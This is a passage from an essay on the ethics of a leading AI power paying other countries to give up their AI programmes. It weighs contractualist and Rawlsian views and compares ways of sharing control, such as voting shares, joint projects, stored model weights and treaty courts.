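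The United States eventually got much of what it wanted without paying residents. In September 2026 the three governments signed a security agreement that allows more American bases on the island. It reaffirms Danish sovereignty and Greenland's right to self-determination and has no end date, according to The Dispute Index's *Trump's Greenland 'permanent control' claim* (2026). President Trump, who had earlier refused to rule out using force, described the agreement as "permanent control over security, and all other needs". Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to Brooks, Dazio and Manenkov's *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and US* (2026).

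The agreement would still apply if Greenland became independent. Greenlanders still seek independence, and a commission on the legal steps is due to report early in 2027, according to Political Wire's *Greenlanders Still Seek Independence After U.S. Deal* (2026). Independence will probably give them less freedom of action than it would have before September.

Two residents' remarks to Brooks and colleagues fit the utilitarian account of fear. One hoped that the "underhanded threats" from Washington would now stop, and said that it was hard for a small person in Greenland to influence such things. Lars Erik Gabrielsen, a mayor in the north, complained that the deal brought "no money to our society. Zero." The deal does promise that contracts for the bases will go to Greenlandic firms as far as possible, but this falls well short of a payout.

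In the running example, a country that refuses the hegemon's offer keeps its 100 and its programme. The Greenland case suggests a worse possibility, in which the stronger country applies pressure until it gets most of what it wanted without paying. If the weaker country must either sell something or lose it, a utilitarian would sell. But the pressure over Greenland was public, and Denmark had allies. Seven European governments, including Denmark's, issued a joint statement that only Denmark and Greenland could decide matters concerning them, and Trump withdrew his threat of force. Under a hegemon, such support would help much less.

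### Learning to like it

The polls and experiments all depend on what people want, and people often come to want what they can get. In Aesop's fable, the fox that can't reach the grapes decides they are sour. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Another example is Berlin's prisoner, who frees himself by learning to like prison.

Havel's grocer is a different case, because he may put up the slogan without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes people who have come to believe in the norms they follow. Some workers accept meaningless jobs because their self-respect depends on not being a "slacker". The political theorist Sharon Krause's mother taught her to shorten her natural stride to walk in a more ladylike way. A girl who learns this early enough may prefer small steps, and would say so if asked.

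Suppose that in the year the payout scheme begins, 50% of a country's people tell pollsters they want to leave it, and that 30 years later only 10% say so. The scheme may have turned out better than they feared. They may have stopped wanting to leave because it has become impossible, now that the engineers have gone and the factories have closed. Or they may still want to leave but think it unwise to tell a pollster. We couldn't tell from the polls alone which explanation was right.

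Utilitarians disagree about whether contentment counts when people have adapted to being dominated. Those who equate well-being with happiness can say that the payout has worked if people have really become content, whatever the cause. That is hard to accept when a slave has learned not to mind slavery. Others count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed and had real alternatives. This handles the slave's case, but someone then has to decide what the recipients would want under better conditions, and the hegemon would want to make that decision itself.

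Adaptation can also work against the payout. Greenlanders who say they would not accept a lower standard of living grew up with hospitals and schools that Danish money helped fund, so they may see that standard as normal rather than as part of a trade. People in a poor but independent country may have learned to take pride in independence because they had little else to be proud of. Their refusal of 200 a year would be sincere, but after 20 years of higher incomes they might be glad that someone had overruled them.

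Asking people before they sign avoids some of these problems, since they haven't yet adapted to the scheme. But they would be guessing what living on a hegemon's money is like, and few could picture either the wealth or the dependence. Opinions from people who have tried the scheme and could still easily leave would be better evidence. A hegemon that wanted to know whether its recipients were content would have to keep leaving easy and see how many did.

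## Could the recipients reasonably reject the bargain?

Even if nine in ten recipients were content, contractualists would compare the tenth's complaint with the strongest complaint anyone would have if the hegemon had arranged things differently.

### How Scanlon's test works

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known form of contractualism in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. On his view, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The test compares the strongest objection any one person would have if people generally lived by a principle with the strongest objection anyone would have to each alternative. The person with the strongest objection to the principle can reasonably reject it if there is an alternative to which nobody has an equally strong objection.

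Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, somewhat regrets calling his theory "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality rests on an agreement. He thinks it rests on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles. So a government's signature on a payout treaty doesn't prove that the recipients couldn't reasonably reject the bargain. The reasons that count are personal ones, based on how a principle would affect someone's own life. A nurse can object that the hegemon could switch off her hospital's software, but not that the payout lowers the world's total happiness.

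The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this test demanded too much. In his example, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. White seems to have the stronger objection, so the test would require Grey to donate, though most people think donating would be generous and not a duty. Scanlon replies that we should compare lives under a general rule, not gains and losses on one occasion. If everyone had to give up organs whenever someone else would benefit more, White could keep the new organ only until a needier patient came along. White would gain much less from this rule than Parfit supposes, and everyone has reason to want secure possession of their own organs.

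A payment of 200 a year that the hegemon can stop at will is worth less than a secure 200. Scanlon thinks people have strong reason to want both freedom from interference and justified confidence that others won't interfere with them, which he, following John Stuart Mill, calls security. This interest in security gives the recipients an objection to a power that the hegemon never uses, even if Pettit is wrong about what freedom is.

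But Scanlon asks for less than Pettit does. He thinks we have the right sort of confidence when we have good grounds to believe that other people accept principles against interfering with us. A hegemon whose leaders and voters firmly accepted such principles would give the recipients that confidence. Republicans would say that the recipients still depended on goodwill, but on Scanlon's view the complaint about security, like Carter and Kramer's, gets weaker as the hegemon becomes more reliable.

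### Three alternatives to the payout

In the running example, the recipients' strongest objection to the payout is that they would live for decades under a power they can't check, and their income could fall to 40 if the payments stopped.

Suppose the alternative to the bargain is that everyone goes on racing and the country keeps its programme and its 100. If the race could easily end in a war or an accident that kills millions, people everywhere have a stronger objection to racing than any complaint about dependence, so the recipients can't reasonably insist on it. If the race is fairly safe and the programme would probably give the country a check on the leader, the recipients' objection to the payout may be stronger than anyone's objection to the race.

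Contractualists disagree about how to weigh the risk of being killed. Some would discount each person's objection to being killed by the chance that it happens, so a 1% risk of death might matter less than decades of certain dependence. Others think that whoever dies has a stronger complaint than anyone else, however unlikely the death was. Applied strictly, this view would forbid building roads, so its supporters need some way to allow small risks.

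If the alternative is no deal, the hegemon pulls ahead anyway and pays nothing, and the country has 100 a year, or less if cheap imports close its factories. Since the country would be dependent either way, its main complaint about the payout is the loss of its programme, which matters only if the programme could have restrained the hegemon. The hegemon can object that it would lose 2% of its income, but that is a weak reason not to triple someone else's. For a country with an income of 10, the case for the payout over nothing is overwhelming.

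Suppose the hegemon could pay the same 200 and also share control, for instance by giving the recipients one of the keys to its most powerful AI. This removes much of the recipients' objection. The hegemon's citizens could complain that foreigners could then block their government's decisions. That is a real loss, but under the plain payout the recipients have no say over a power that could ruin them. A more serious objection comes from people anywhere who might die if sharing control helped a reckless government or a terrorist group build a weapon. If the hegemon can share control without adding much to that danger, the recipients can reasonably reject the plain payout.

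| If the alternative is | Strongest objection to the payout | Strongest objection to the alternative | Can recipients reasonably reject the payout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous race | Decades of dependence | Death in a war or accident | No |
| A fairly safe race that the country might do well in | Decades of dependence | 100 a year instead of 300 | Probably |
| No deal and no payout | Loss of a programme, perhaps a weak one | The same hegemon and less money | Usually not |
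| The same payment with shared control | Dependence the hegemon could have avoided | Foreign vetoes, and perhaps more dangerous weapons | Yes, if sharing is safe enough |

The verdict therefore depends on which alternatives are available. Scanlon assumes that people are looking for principles that others couldn't reasonably reject either. On that assumption, shared control is unavailable if it is impossible or too dangerous, but not if the hegemon just prefers to keep control and will never agree to share it. Otherwise, the strongest party could win any moral argument by refusing to consider the alternatives.

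A minister who has to decide whether to sign can't argue this way, because she has to take the hegemon's refusal as given. She could correctly believe that the bargain wrongs her country and that her country should still take it. Scanlon's test is about whether the hegemon treats the recipients fairly, so if the bargain fails the test, that is not always a reason for them to refuse the money.

### Liberty, self-respect and a say

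In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. He argued that they would protect basic liberties first. Once a society has met people's basic needs and they can actually use their liberties, nobody may trade those liberties for more money. Rawls thought that each gain in wealth then matters less, while the freedom to live by one's own plans matters more.

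For payouts, this means the recipients' income makes a large difference. A country with 10 a year might accept less liberty for a time to reach the conditions in which people can use their liberties. A comfortable country with 100 could refuse 200 a year, or even 2,000. In the utilitarian's break-even calculation, by contrast, a larger payment always justifies a larger risk.

Rawls gave liberty this priority only within a single society, so applying it between countries extends his argument. The liberties he had in mind belong to individuals and include free speech, freedom of conscience and the vote. Citizens of a recipient country might keep all of these while their government loses control of its trade policy. His argument is stronger if the hegemon's power reaches further, for example if newspapers are afraid to criticise it or elections can no longer change anything it cares about.

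Rawls called self-respect perhaps the most important of the primary goods, the things everyone has reason to want whatever their plans, because without it nothing may seem worth doing. In a just society, he thought, people get it from publicly having the same rights as everyone else, not from their share of the income. This would explain why a well-paid client might still have a grievance. But parents who can't feed their children may also lose their self-respect, and the payout could restore it. The grievance is also weaker if Kolodny is right that a person can't be the social inferior of a state.

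In his 2018 book *Why Does Inequality Matter?*, Scanlon argues that people have several reasons to object to inequality, including that it can give some people an unacceptable degree of control over the lives of others. In the running example, the payout narrows the income gap but may give the hegemon more control, since the country has closed its programme and could lose the payment. Someone who objected to control might therefore prefer the wider gap, although someone who objected only to the size of the gap would welcome the deal.

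Rainer Forst, whose idea of multiple domination Gädeke uses, bases his theory on a right to justification, which entitles people to good reasons for the rules they live under. Those reasons have to be reciprocal, so that nobody claims a privilege they deny to others, and general, so that everyone affected could share them. "We got there first" would not justify a permanent monopoly on frontier AI, because a country that came second could not be expected to share that reason.

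In *Two Pictures of Justice*, Forst argues that we should ask who decides what people receive before we ask what they receive. If a kind ruler gave everyone exactly the right amount, people would still be mere recipients, with no standing to demand reasons or change the rules. On this view, raising the payout from 200 to 400 a year doesn't answer the complaint at all.

Forst is closer to the republicans than Scanlon is, because he wants the recipients themselves to be able to ask for reasons and contest them in working institutions. On Scanlon's view, a philosopher could in principle work out alone whether anyone could reasonably reject the payout. Forst's view is less convincing when people urgently need what the hegemon is offering. A mother whose child needs a vaccine could reasonably take it now and argue about the rules later, though she will then have less to bargain with.

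### When a rich country has given enough

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argued that well-ordered peoples have a duty to assist societies that lack the resources or institutions to govern themselves decently. The duty ends once a society can run its own affairs, even if it is still fairly poor. Rawls imagined two countries that start out equally rich. One saves and industrialises, the other prefers a more leisurely life, and some decades later the first is twice as wealthy. He saw no reason to tax the first for the benefit of the second.

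By this standard, a well-governed country with 100 a year has no claim to any payout, so a payout of 200 is generous. Its citizens also can't complain that the hegemon keeps 9,800. Elizabeth Ashford, whom Scanlon quotes, argues by contrast that comparing people's objections leads to an extremely demanding duty to help those in need, because helping costs the rich so little. A country with 300 isn't necessarily in need, but a country with 10 is, and on her reasoning it could demand far more than 2% of the hegemon's income.

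Rawls's cut-off doesn't settle the question of dependence. He thought the purpose of assistance was to make a society able to govern itself. A payout that leads a country to close its AI programme, lose its engineers and live on transfers could work against that purpose while making the country richer. His example also depends on the two countries having chosen how much to save. A gap that comes from a head start of a few months, and grows because the followers agreed to stop competing, seems much less like a difference in tastes.

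### Why not just ask them?

The simplest defence of the payout is that the recipients agreed to it and it leaves everyone better off. If a country prefers 300 a year without a programme to 100 a year with one, and the hegemon prefers to pay, the deal seems to wrong no one.

Scanlon thinks choice matters because deciding which commitments to take on protects people from burdens they don't want, not because consent has a moral power of its own. Someone who could have avoided a promise by keeping quiet has a weak complaint about having to keep it. On his view, consent counts for more when refusing is a good option. A country with a decent income and a working programme has a real choice, so its signature does more to justify the terms than that of a country with 10 a year and a measles epidemic, even though the second country has more reason to sign.

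Consent is also weak if people don't understand what they are selling. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation, knew little about shares, and sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, so a few insiders ended up owning a great deal. Few people today know what a frontier AI programme will be worth in 20 years. Their children, who will live with the result, have no part in the decision.

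In 1690 John Locke wrote that a man can't put himself under another's "Absolute, Arbitrary Power", because he has no such power over his own life to give away. But Locke allowed agreements that limited the master's power, and held that this was no longer slavery (Ellerman 2024). A treaty that listed the only grounds on which the hegemon could stop paying would be closer to such an agreement than one that left the decision to the hegemon. It would still limit only the hegemon's power over the payments, since its army and hackers don't get their power from the treaty.

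### Bargains struck from weakness

A second family of social contract theories goes back to Thomas Hobbes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry, Hobbesian theorists assume that people are self-interested and try to show that such people would agree to moral rules. Contractualists such as Rawls and Scanlon start instead from the idea that we owe one another a justification. What self-interested people would agree to depends heavily on what each side would have without an agreement.

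The economist James Buchanan accepted the starting point of a bargain however unequal it was. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*, he describes people living without law, who spend effort raiding each other and defending what they have. Both sides can gain by agreeing to disarm. If one side is much stronger, he writes, the agreement may be something like a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence.

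Suppose a weak man grows 10 baskets of food a year. A strong man takes 6 in raids, which require effort worth 2 baskets, and the weak man spends 2 on defence. That leaves the weak man with 2 baskets and the strong man with a net gain of 4. If the weak man instead hands over 7 baskets and the raids stop, he keeps 3 and the strong man gets 7. Both are better off, so on this way of counting, both have reason to accept the bargain.

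Buchanan said slavery violated elementary fairness, but he wanted to show that his theory could explain any institution, including slavery, as an agreement. He also held that reforms need the consent of everyone whose rights they change. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, argues that slaveowners could then have vetoed abolition. When Britain ended slavery in its colonies in the 1830s, it compensated the owners. That may have avoided a war, but it also rewarded people for having owned slaves.

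The philosopher David Gauthier replied that slaves would walk away if their masters took off the chains and dismissed the guards. In the example, a weak man agreed to give up 7 of his 10 baskets only because he feared raids, so he would keep all 10 once the threat ended. Buchanan answered in 1988 that we can call a bargain coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative, and that independence wasn't feasible for the slave while the master was there. Meadowcroft objects that the master himself had removed the alternatives. A hegemon that refuses to share control and then defends the payout as the best deal available does something similar. Meadowcroft proposes a right of exit, which would let us distinguish real agreements from those that only force keeps in place.

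In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) adapts a rule from Locke for fair starting points in bargaining. Nobody may start with an advantage gained by making others worse off. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right constraints?* that Gauthier measures "worse off" against what the other person could have expected if you had not been there, so failing to help someone doesn't count as making them worse off.

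Under this rule, a hegemon could fairly refuse to share its models, but it could not bargain with threats to hack a country's power grid. Economic harm is harder to judge. Suppose the hegemon's cheap imports have reduced a country's annual income from 100 to 40, and it now offers 30 a year. Accepting would raise the country's income to 70, but without the hegemon it would have had 100. If the hegemon had done the damage with cyberattacks, the offer would clearly be unfair under Gauthier's rule. The comparison seems to give the same answer for ordinary competition, although Gauthier wants to leave room for competitive markets.

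Gauthier's rule does little about a lead that the hegemon built by its own work. Lehning complains that people bring their talents to Gauthier's bargain without anyone having agreed that talents should count. Rawls thought nobody deserves the advantages of being born talented, and he would object to letting such differences decide the terms. A country that was a year ahead in AI when the technology took off is in a similar position to a person born with a rare talent.

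Gauthier also predicts that bargains that break his rule will tend to be unstable, lasting only with the help of things such as ideology, historical accident and differences in technology. This gives an ordinary power a good reason to offer fair terms, since its lead will probably shrink. The reason is weak for an AI hegemon that expects its lead to last, because a permanent difference in technology could sustain an unfair bargain indefinitely. Contractualists don't need Gauthier's prediction, because they can object to the terms even if nobody will ever be able to break them.

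Unlike Buchanan's slave contract, the payout moves money from the strong to the weak, and most people would much rather receive 200 a year than hand over most of their harvest. But in both cases, the weaker side's bad alternative makes the offer look good. Rawls described this general problem when he wrote that, without fair starting conditions, shares are distributed "to each according to his threat advantage".

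### A hundred and one units

The parties could avoid bargaining from weakness by making the deal before anyone knows who will be weak. The same Forethought paper describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of winning a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would hold 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. As in the break-even calculation, both value resources by their logarithm.

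Using logarithms to base 10, the gamble is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as 100 units for certain. Each side would therefore prefer any amount above 100 to the gamble. An even split of 5,000 each is far better for both, but a split of 101 to 9,899, in either direction, is also better for both than the gamble.

All three splits pass if the only test is whether each side prefers the deal to racing. Adding up the units doesn't distinguish them either, because the total is always 10,000. A utilitarian who adds up the logarithms of the shares would rank the even split (3.70 + 3.70 = 7.40) above the lopsided one (2.00 + 4.00 = 6.00). But no calculation based only on the size of the shares can distinguish an even split in which each side controls its own 5,000 from one in which one side can freeze the other's.

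Under Scanlon's test, the side with 101 could clearly reject the lopsided split, because an even split was possible and would have given it almost 50 times as much. The side with 9,899 can object that an even split would roughly halve its share, but the two sides had the same chances when they negotiated, so neither can point to anything that entitles it to more. The side with 101 would also be living next to a power 98 times its size, which could take the 101 away. If the chance of being left with 1 were more than about 0.2%, the gamble would have been better. With 5,000 units, that chance would have to be above 46%.

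The model becomes less favourable to the weaker side as that side's chance of winning falls. If the United States had a 99% chance of winning, it would want at least 91% of the resources, and China should prefer any share above about 1.1 units to the gamble. According to the model, a country with almost no chance of winning the race should accept almost any payout. A contractualist would say that this willingness reflects how badly the country needs a deal, which doesn't make the terms fair.

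Forethought recommends early deals partly for this reason. While both sides are unsure who will win, they have to consider what losing would be like, much as people do behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Once the winner is clear, the terms depend more on who can threaten whom. Forethought acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because real negotiators know a good deal about their chances. It also acknowledges that people might lock in terms before they understand them. It suggests expiry dates, and notes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years.

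Most countries would not be party to the deal. Forethought generally argues that these deals make the parties better off and hurt nobody else. But two powers that divide the world's future resources between them may no longer need to compete for smaller countries' support. A small country that could once have played one off against the other might then have to accept whatever they offered. Its citizens could object to the deal even if the United States and China each got exactly half.

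## What would have to be shared besides money?

A small country that the two leaders leave out of their bargain needs some power that they can't easily take away. So does a country that has already accepted 200 a year. A leader could give such a country votes in an AI company, a seat in a joint project or copies of the best models. A few countries already have some power because they make parts that the leader can't do without. People have proposed all of these sources of power, though often for reasons that have little to do with freedom.

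### What the sharing is for

In their full report for GovAI, Clare and colleagues find three motives behind calls to share AI's benefits. Some people want poorer countries to grow faster. Others want countries to be able to develop, adopt and regulate technology by their own values, without undue outside influence, which the report calls technological self-determination. The third motive is geopolitical. Leading states often want partners, customers and support for their own rules on AI.

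If the aim is growth, money works well, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. A leader that wants loyal partners has reason to offer something it can take back, such as access to its models. If the aim is self-determination, a country needs computing power, data, training and know-how together, since a country with chips but no engineers can't train a model. Clare and colleagues suggest sharing governance as well. They cite a UN count of seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none.

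The motives can conflict, since a leading state may benefit from the dependence that undermines self-determination. Clare and colleagues add that a leader could restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. The deal in the running example serves growth and the leader's interests, but it works directly against self-determination because the recipient has to close its programme.

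### Who controls the machines

If machines come to produce most of the world's income, it will matter who controls them as well as who gets the money. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks ways of sharing wealth by how much control they give people over capital. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do essentially any job.) The paper's ranking is for citizens of one country, and the last column below extends it to payments between countries.

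| Scheme | Who controls the capital | Nearest equivalent between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Rich owners | A gift the hegemon can stop |
| Universal basic income | Owners, under laws made by politicians whom recipients elect | A yearly grant, but recipients have no vote |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | Shares that the recipient's government owns |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen, as a shareholder | Shares that the recipient's citizens own |
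| Basic capital plus kill switches | Citizens who can also redirect or shut down machines | Recipients who can shut down some of the hegemon's machines |

To foreign recipients without a vote, a yearly grant would hardly differ from philanthropy. Trammell and Ho say that, to their knowledge, nobody proposes relying on philanthropy at home.

They don't think transfers must collapse once people's work loses its value. Rich countries already support many people whose labour isn't worth much, especially the elderly. But the elderly can vote, and their children will be old one day, whereas a hegemon's voters will never become citizens of the countries it pays.

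Trammell and Ho also ask why a government shouldn't just hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want control. One answer is that each person's ownership also protects others, because widely held capital makes it harder for a few owners to dominate everyone. The same applies to countries. If ten recipient countries each spend their 200 on better hospitals, they do little to restrain the hegemon, although all ten would be safer if each had bought some control.

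Who should hold the shares depends on the country. An autocrat who runs a wealth fund gets the votes as well as the dividends. Giving citizens shares in their own names avoids this, but 10 million small shareholders would find it hard to act together. A fund run by a democratic government can vote all its shares at once, and Trammell and Ho accept that it might give people more control than separate holdings would.

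### Votes in an AI company

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests letting people and governments worldwide buy into the companies that develop AGI. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Rival states could invest too, with each country perhaps capped at 20%. Bostrom mainly compares this with a project owned by the US government, which would exclude 95.8% of humanity.

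In his illustration, shares carry one, ten or 1,000 votes each. Anyone might buy the one-vote shares, while only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. Founders might get the 1,000-vote shares. Suppose a company has 900 one-vote shares, all owned by foreigners, and 100 founder shares with 1,000 votes each. Foreigners would receive 90% of the dividends but have 0.9% of the votes.

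A country needs to know what its shares allow it to do. Suppose a country owns 10% of a company in the hegemon's jurisdiction that pays 2,000 a year in dividends. The country gets 200 a year whether or not its shares carry votes. The hegemon's investors hold 52% of the votes, and the company's charter requires a two-thirds majority to cut off a country's AI services or dividends.

If those investors propose to cut the country off and it has no votes, it can only plead. With 10% of the votes, it can't stop them alone, because blocking the proposal takes more than a third. But if three other recipients with 8% each join it, the four have 34% and the proposal fails. They have a reason to join, since any of them could be next. Because the country needs allies, it can't use its votes alone to force concessions from the company, which weakens the objection that sharing control gives every foreign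 government a veto.

By Pettit's standard, shares with votes are a real improvement on shares without them, because they let the people exposed to the power check it, even if nobody could tell the difference in a quiet year. But the check is fragile, because the hegemon's investors need only another 14.7% of the votes to defeat it, and its government could pay other recipients for their votes, much as American aid rose for countries with a seat on the Security Council.

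The government can also override shareholders. Bostrom accepts that the host government could forbid a company to develop or sell a product, and notes that the United States can already cap foreign stakes or restrict foreigners' votes on national security grounds. A foreign shareholder with a 10% stake could not have voted down the US government's June 2026 order that Anthropic cut off foreign users.

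Other governments would still have some recourse. They could regulate the company's products at home, sue in American courts if it had a legal duty to serve the public and neglected it, or seize its data centres on their soil. Bostrom also hopes that wealthy and influential Americans who own shares would defend everyone's property rights to protect their own. This is a good reason to expect them to resist nationalisation, but a weaker reason to expect them to resist an order that only takes votes away from foreigners, since they would lose nothing by it and might gain.

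### A seat in a joint project

Governments could instead run the project together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, as a precedent. In 1964 the United States had 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European votes. For some decisions, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. From 1973 the agreement capped the American share at 40%.

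The United States gave up this control, although the Europeans couldn't have built a rival system, because it wanted a quick deal and a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. That is encouraging for countries with little to bargain with, but a hegemon would lack the propaganda motive because it would have no comparable rival.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model for AI. The founders would be the United States and eight allies that share its intelligence or help make its chips. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. Any four allies could therefore block a major decision, although all eight together would own only 15% of the project.

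The plan offers much less control to everyone else. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the 10% of equity that the founders set aside. The founders would divide half of this 10% equally among the countries and half by population. If 190 countries took part, a country of 10 million people would own about 0.03% of the project. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get board seats. So the founders would share power, but most recipients would get something very like a payout.

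To stop the United States from seizing the project, half the data centres would be abroad and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If it proved technically possible, the founders would also split the encrypted weights, so that nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of them cooperated. The Americans might still remove the switches, or copy the weights while the model was running. Bostrom suggests a milder kind of switch, in which a data centre keeps running only while enough countries send it signed messages. With twelve countries and a minimum of five messages, at least eight would have to withhold their messages to stop it.

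*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to build such rules into the chips. Changing the rules would require the approval of a set number of states, and a country that disliked a change could fall back on baseline rules that nobody could take away. This would suit a recipient that mainly wants its hospitals' software to keep working. The leader could avoid the rules by making new chips without them, though this would not disable the chips already abroad.

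### Models and machines at home

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, warn that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company behind it gives a government control. A large data centre on its own soil might therefore make a country feel safer than it is. Liu and Turobov count nine positions in the AI supply chain for companies based in Switzerland, but only one on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they count one for companies based there and four on its territory.

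*Sovereign by necessity?* notes that firms using Anthropic's models through different cloud platforms all lost access at the same time in June. The order applied to the company that supplied the models, so the location of the computers would not have made a difference. Protection comes from having the model weights, enough chips to run them, and engineers who can keep the system running without the supplier's help.

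Open models are the simplest way for other countries to get the weights. Suppose a leader promises to publish each of its models a year after release, and later breaks the promise. Other countries would keep the models it had already published. If the ability of the best models doubles every year, the newest open model would be half as good as the best one when publication stopped, and a quarter as good a year later. A country that relied on remote access would lose it as soon as the leader cut it off. However, sharing control in this way can spread dangerous capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that capable AI makes it easier for terrorists and other rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

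### Something the leader needs

Some countries already have power over the leader because they make things it can't easily replace. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think such positions in the supply chain are valuable in almost any future, and most valuable in those that threaten middle powers' economic and political standing.

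Under Davidson's plan for Forethought, allies would keep supplying chips to the United States, which would keep selling them frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies get. If the world came to take superintelligence seriously enough, allies could also demand kill switches in American data centres, so that they could respond if the United States cut off their access once it no longer needed their chips.

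The record so far is discouraging. Between 2022 and 2024 the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling some of its older machines to China. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior officials on both sides and concluded that ASML by itself gave the Dutch little leverage. The United States could have used a rule that lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. None of the former American officials named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for not using it sooner, and the main reason was that the Biden administration believed in working with allies. In republican terms, much of the Dutch freedom to act depended on American goodwill.

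Dylan concludes that a country has real leverage only if the leader can't easily replace what it supplies, the leader would lose more than the country if supplies stopped, and the country can withstand the leader's retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands met only the first condition. ASML's most advanced machines get their light source from San Diego, so the Dutch could hardly have stopped shipments without ruining ASML. This single case concerned sales to China rather than access to AI. Several suppliers acting together, in a dispute they cared about more, might do better.

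This kind of threat may also work only once. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls leverage in the AI supply chain a possible "depreciating asset", since companies will look for other suppliers after the first threat. A country should therefore trade this leverage for something more durable, such as model weights or votes, before the leader finds another supplier. It should also keep its chip factories out of any deal to close its AI programme.

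Davidson also advises middle powers to use more frontier AI, because AI companies are reluctant to lose big customers. But suppose a country pays American companies 5 a year for AI that is worth 60 a year to it. A cut-off costs the companies 5 and the country 60, and if the country doubles its use, both figures double. The country would gain a little leverage but become much more dependent. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to a related idea, that Europe should accept almost any terms for access to the latest models, including concessions on energy and permits for the companies that build data centres. Such concessions are a poor exchange if the country can't reverse them but the leader can withdraw access.

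### Courts and treaties

A treaty can bind the leading AI powers to each other while leaving other countries out of the main decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China. The council would set policy, approve the budget and certain inspections, and appoint the head of the organisation, and each of the two could veto the technical body's decisions. Other members could consult and cooperate, and they would be safer if the treaty prevented a disaster, but they would have no veto on the council.

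A court open to all members would give them more, because the hegemon would have to state its reasons for cutting a country off, and judges it didn't appoint could reject them. This would meet Lovett's demand for rules that constrain power only if the hegemon obeyed the court. Wood wants a world state partly because nobody can make a strong country obey. A less drastic remedy is for the hegemon to deposit money or a locked copy of a model in the recipient's country when it signs. The court could then release the deposit by ruling against the hegemon, without the hegemon having to do anything more.

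### How the arrangements compare

Lovett's three factors are useful here too. The table assumes a recipient with one of these arrangements and nothing else.

| Arrangement | Exit cost | Balance of power | How arbitrary the leader's power is | How the leader could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting dividend | High | Hardly changes | Company and host government decide | Stop the dividend or freeze the shares |
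| Voting shares | High, but harder to impose | Shifts a little if holders vote together | Company needs some foreign votes, host government doesn't | Override the company or cancel foreign votes |
| Seat with a shared veto | Lower while the veto holds | Shifts towards members with seats | Major decisions need others' consent | Seize the project's machines or build its own |
| Weights and computers at home | Lower, because old models keep running | Shifts a little | Unchanged for newer models | Withhold updates, chips and repairs |
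| Place in the chip supply chain | Unchanged, but the leader loses too | Shifts while the leader needs the parts | Leader can still act, at a price | Find other suppliers or use its export rules |
| Good open models | Low if they stay near the frontier | Shifts a little towards all followers | None over models already published | Stop publishing new ones |
| Treaty court | Unchanged | Hardly changes | Lower if the leader obeys | Ignore the ruling or leave the treaty |

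Few of these arrangements work well alone, but some work well together. A country that stores model weights domestically can more safely vote against the hegemon, and votes can stop the hegemon from withholding the chips needed to run those weights.

### What would cost the leader least

Complete independence is out of reach for most countries, and they may not need it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) defines digital sovereignty as a set of practical abilities, including changing suppliers, auditing systems and keeping essential services running during a disruption. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* similarly advises middle powers to build enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from turning into subordination.

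A stored copy of an older model would probably give a country the most protection relative to what the hegemon gives up. Suppose AI services are worth 60 a year to a country, and replacing them would take three years. The country loses 180 if it is cut off suddenly, or 90 if it has a working copy of last year's model that is half as useful. If the hegemon also gives a year's notice, as a treaty could require, the loss falls to 60, because the country loses nothing in the first year. The copy would still work if the hegemon broke its promise to give notice.

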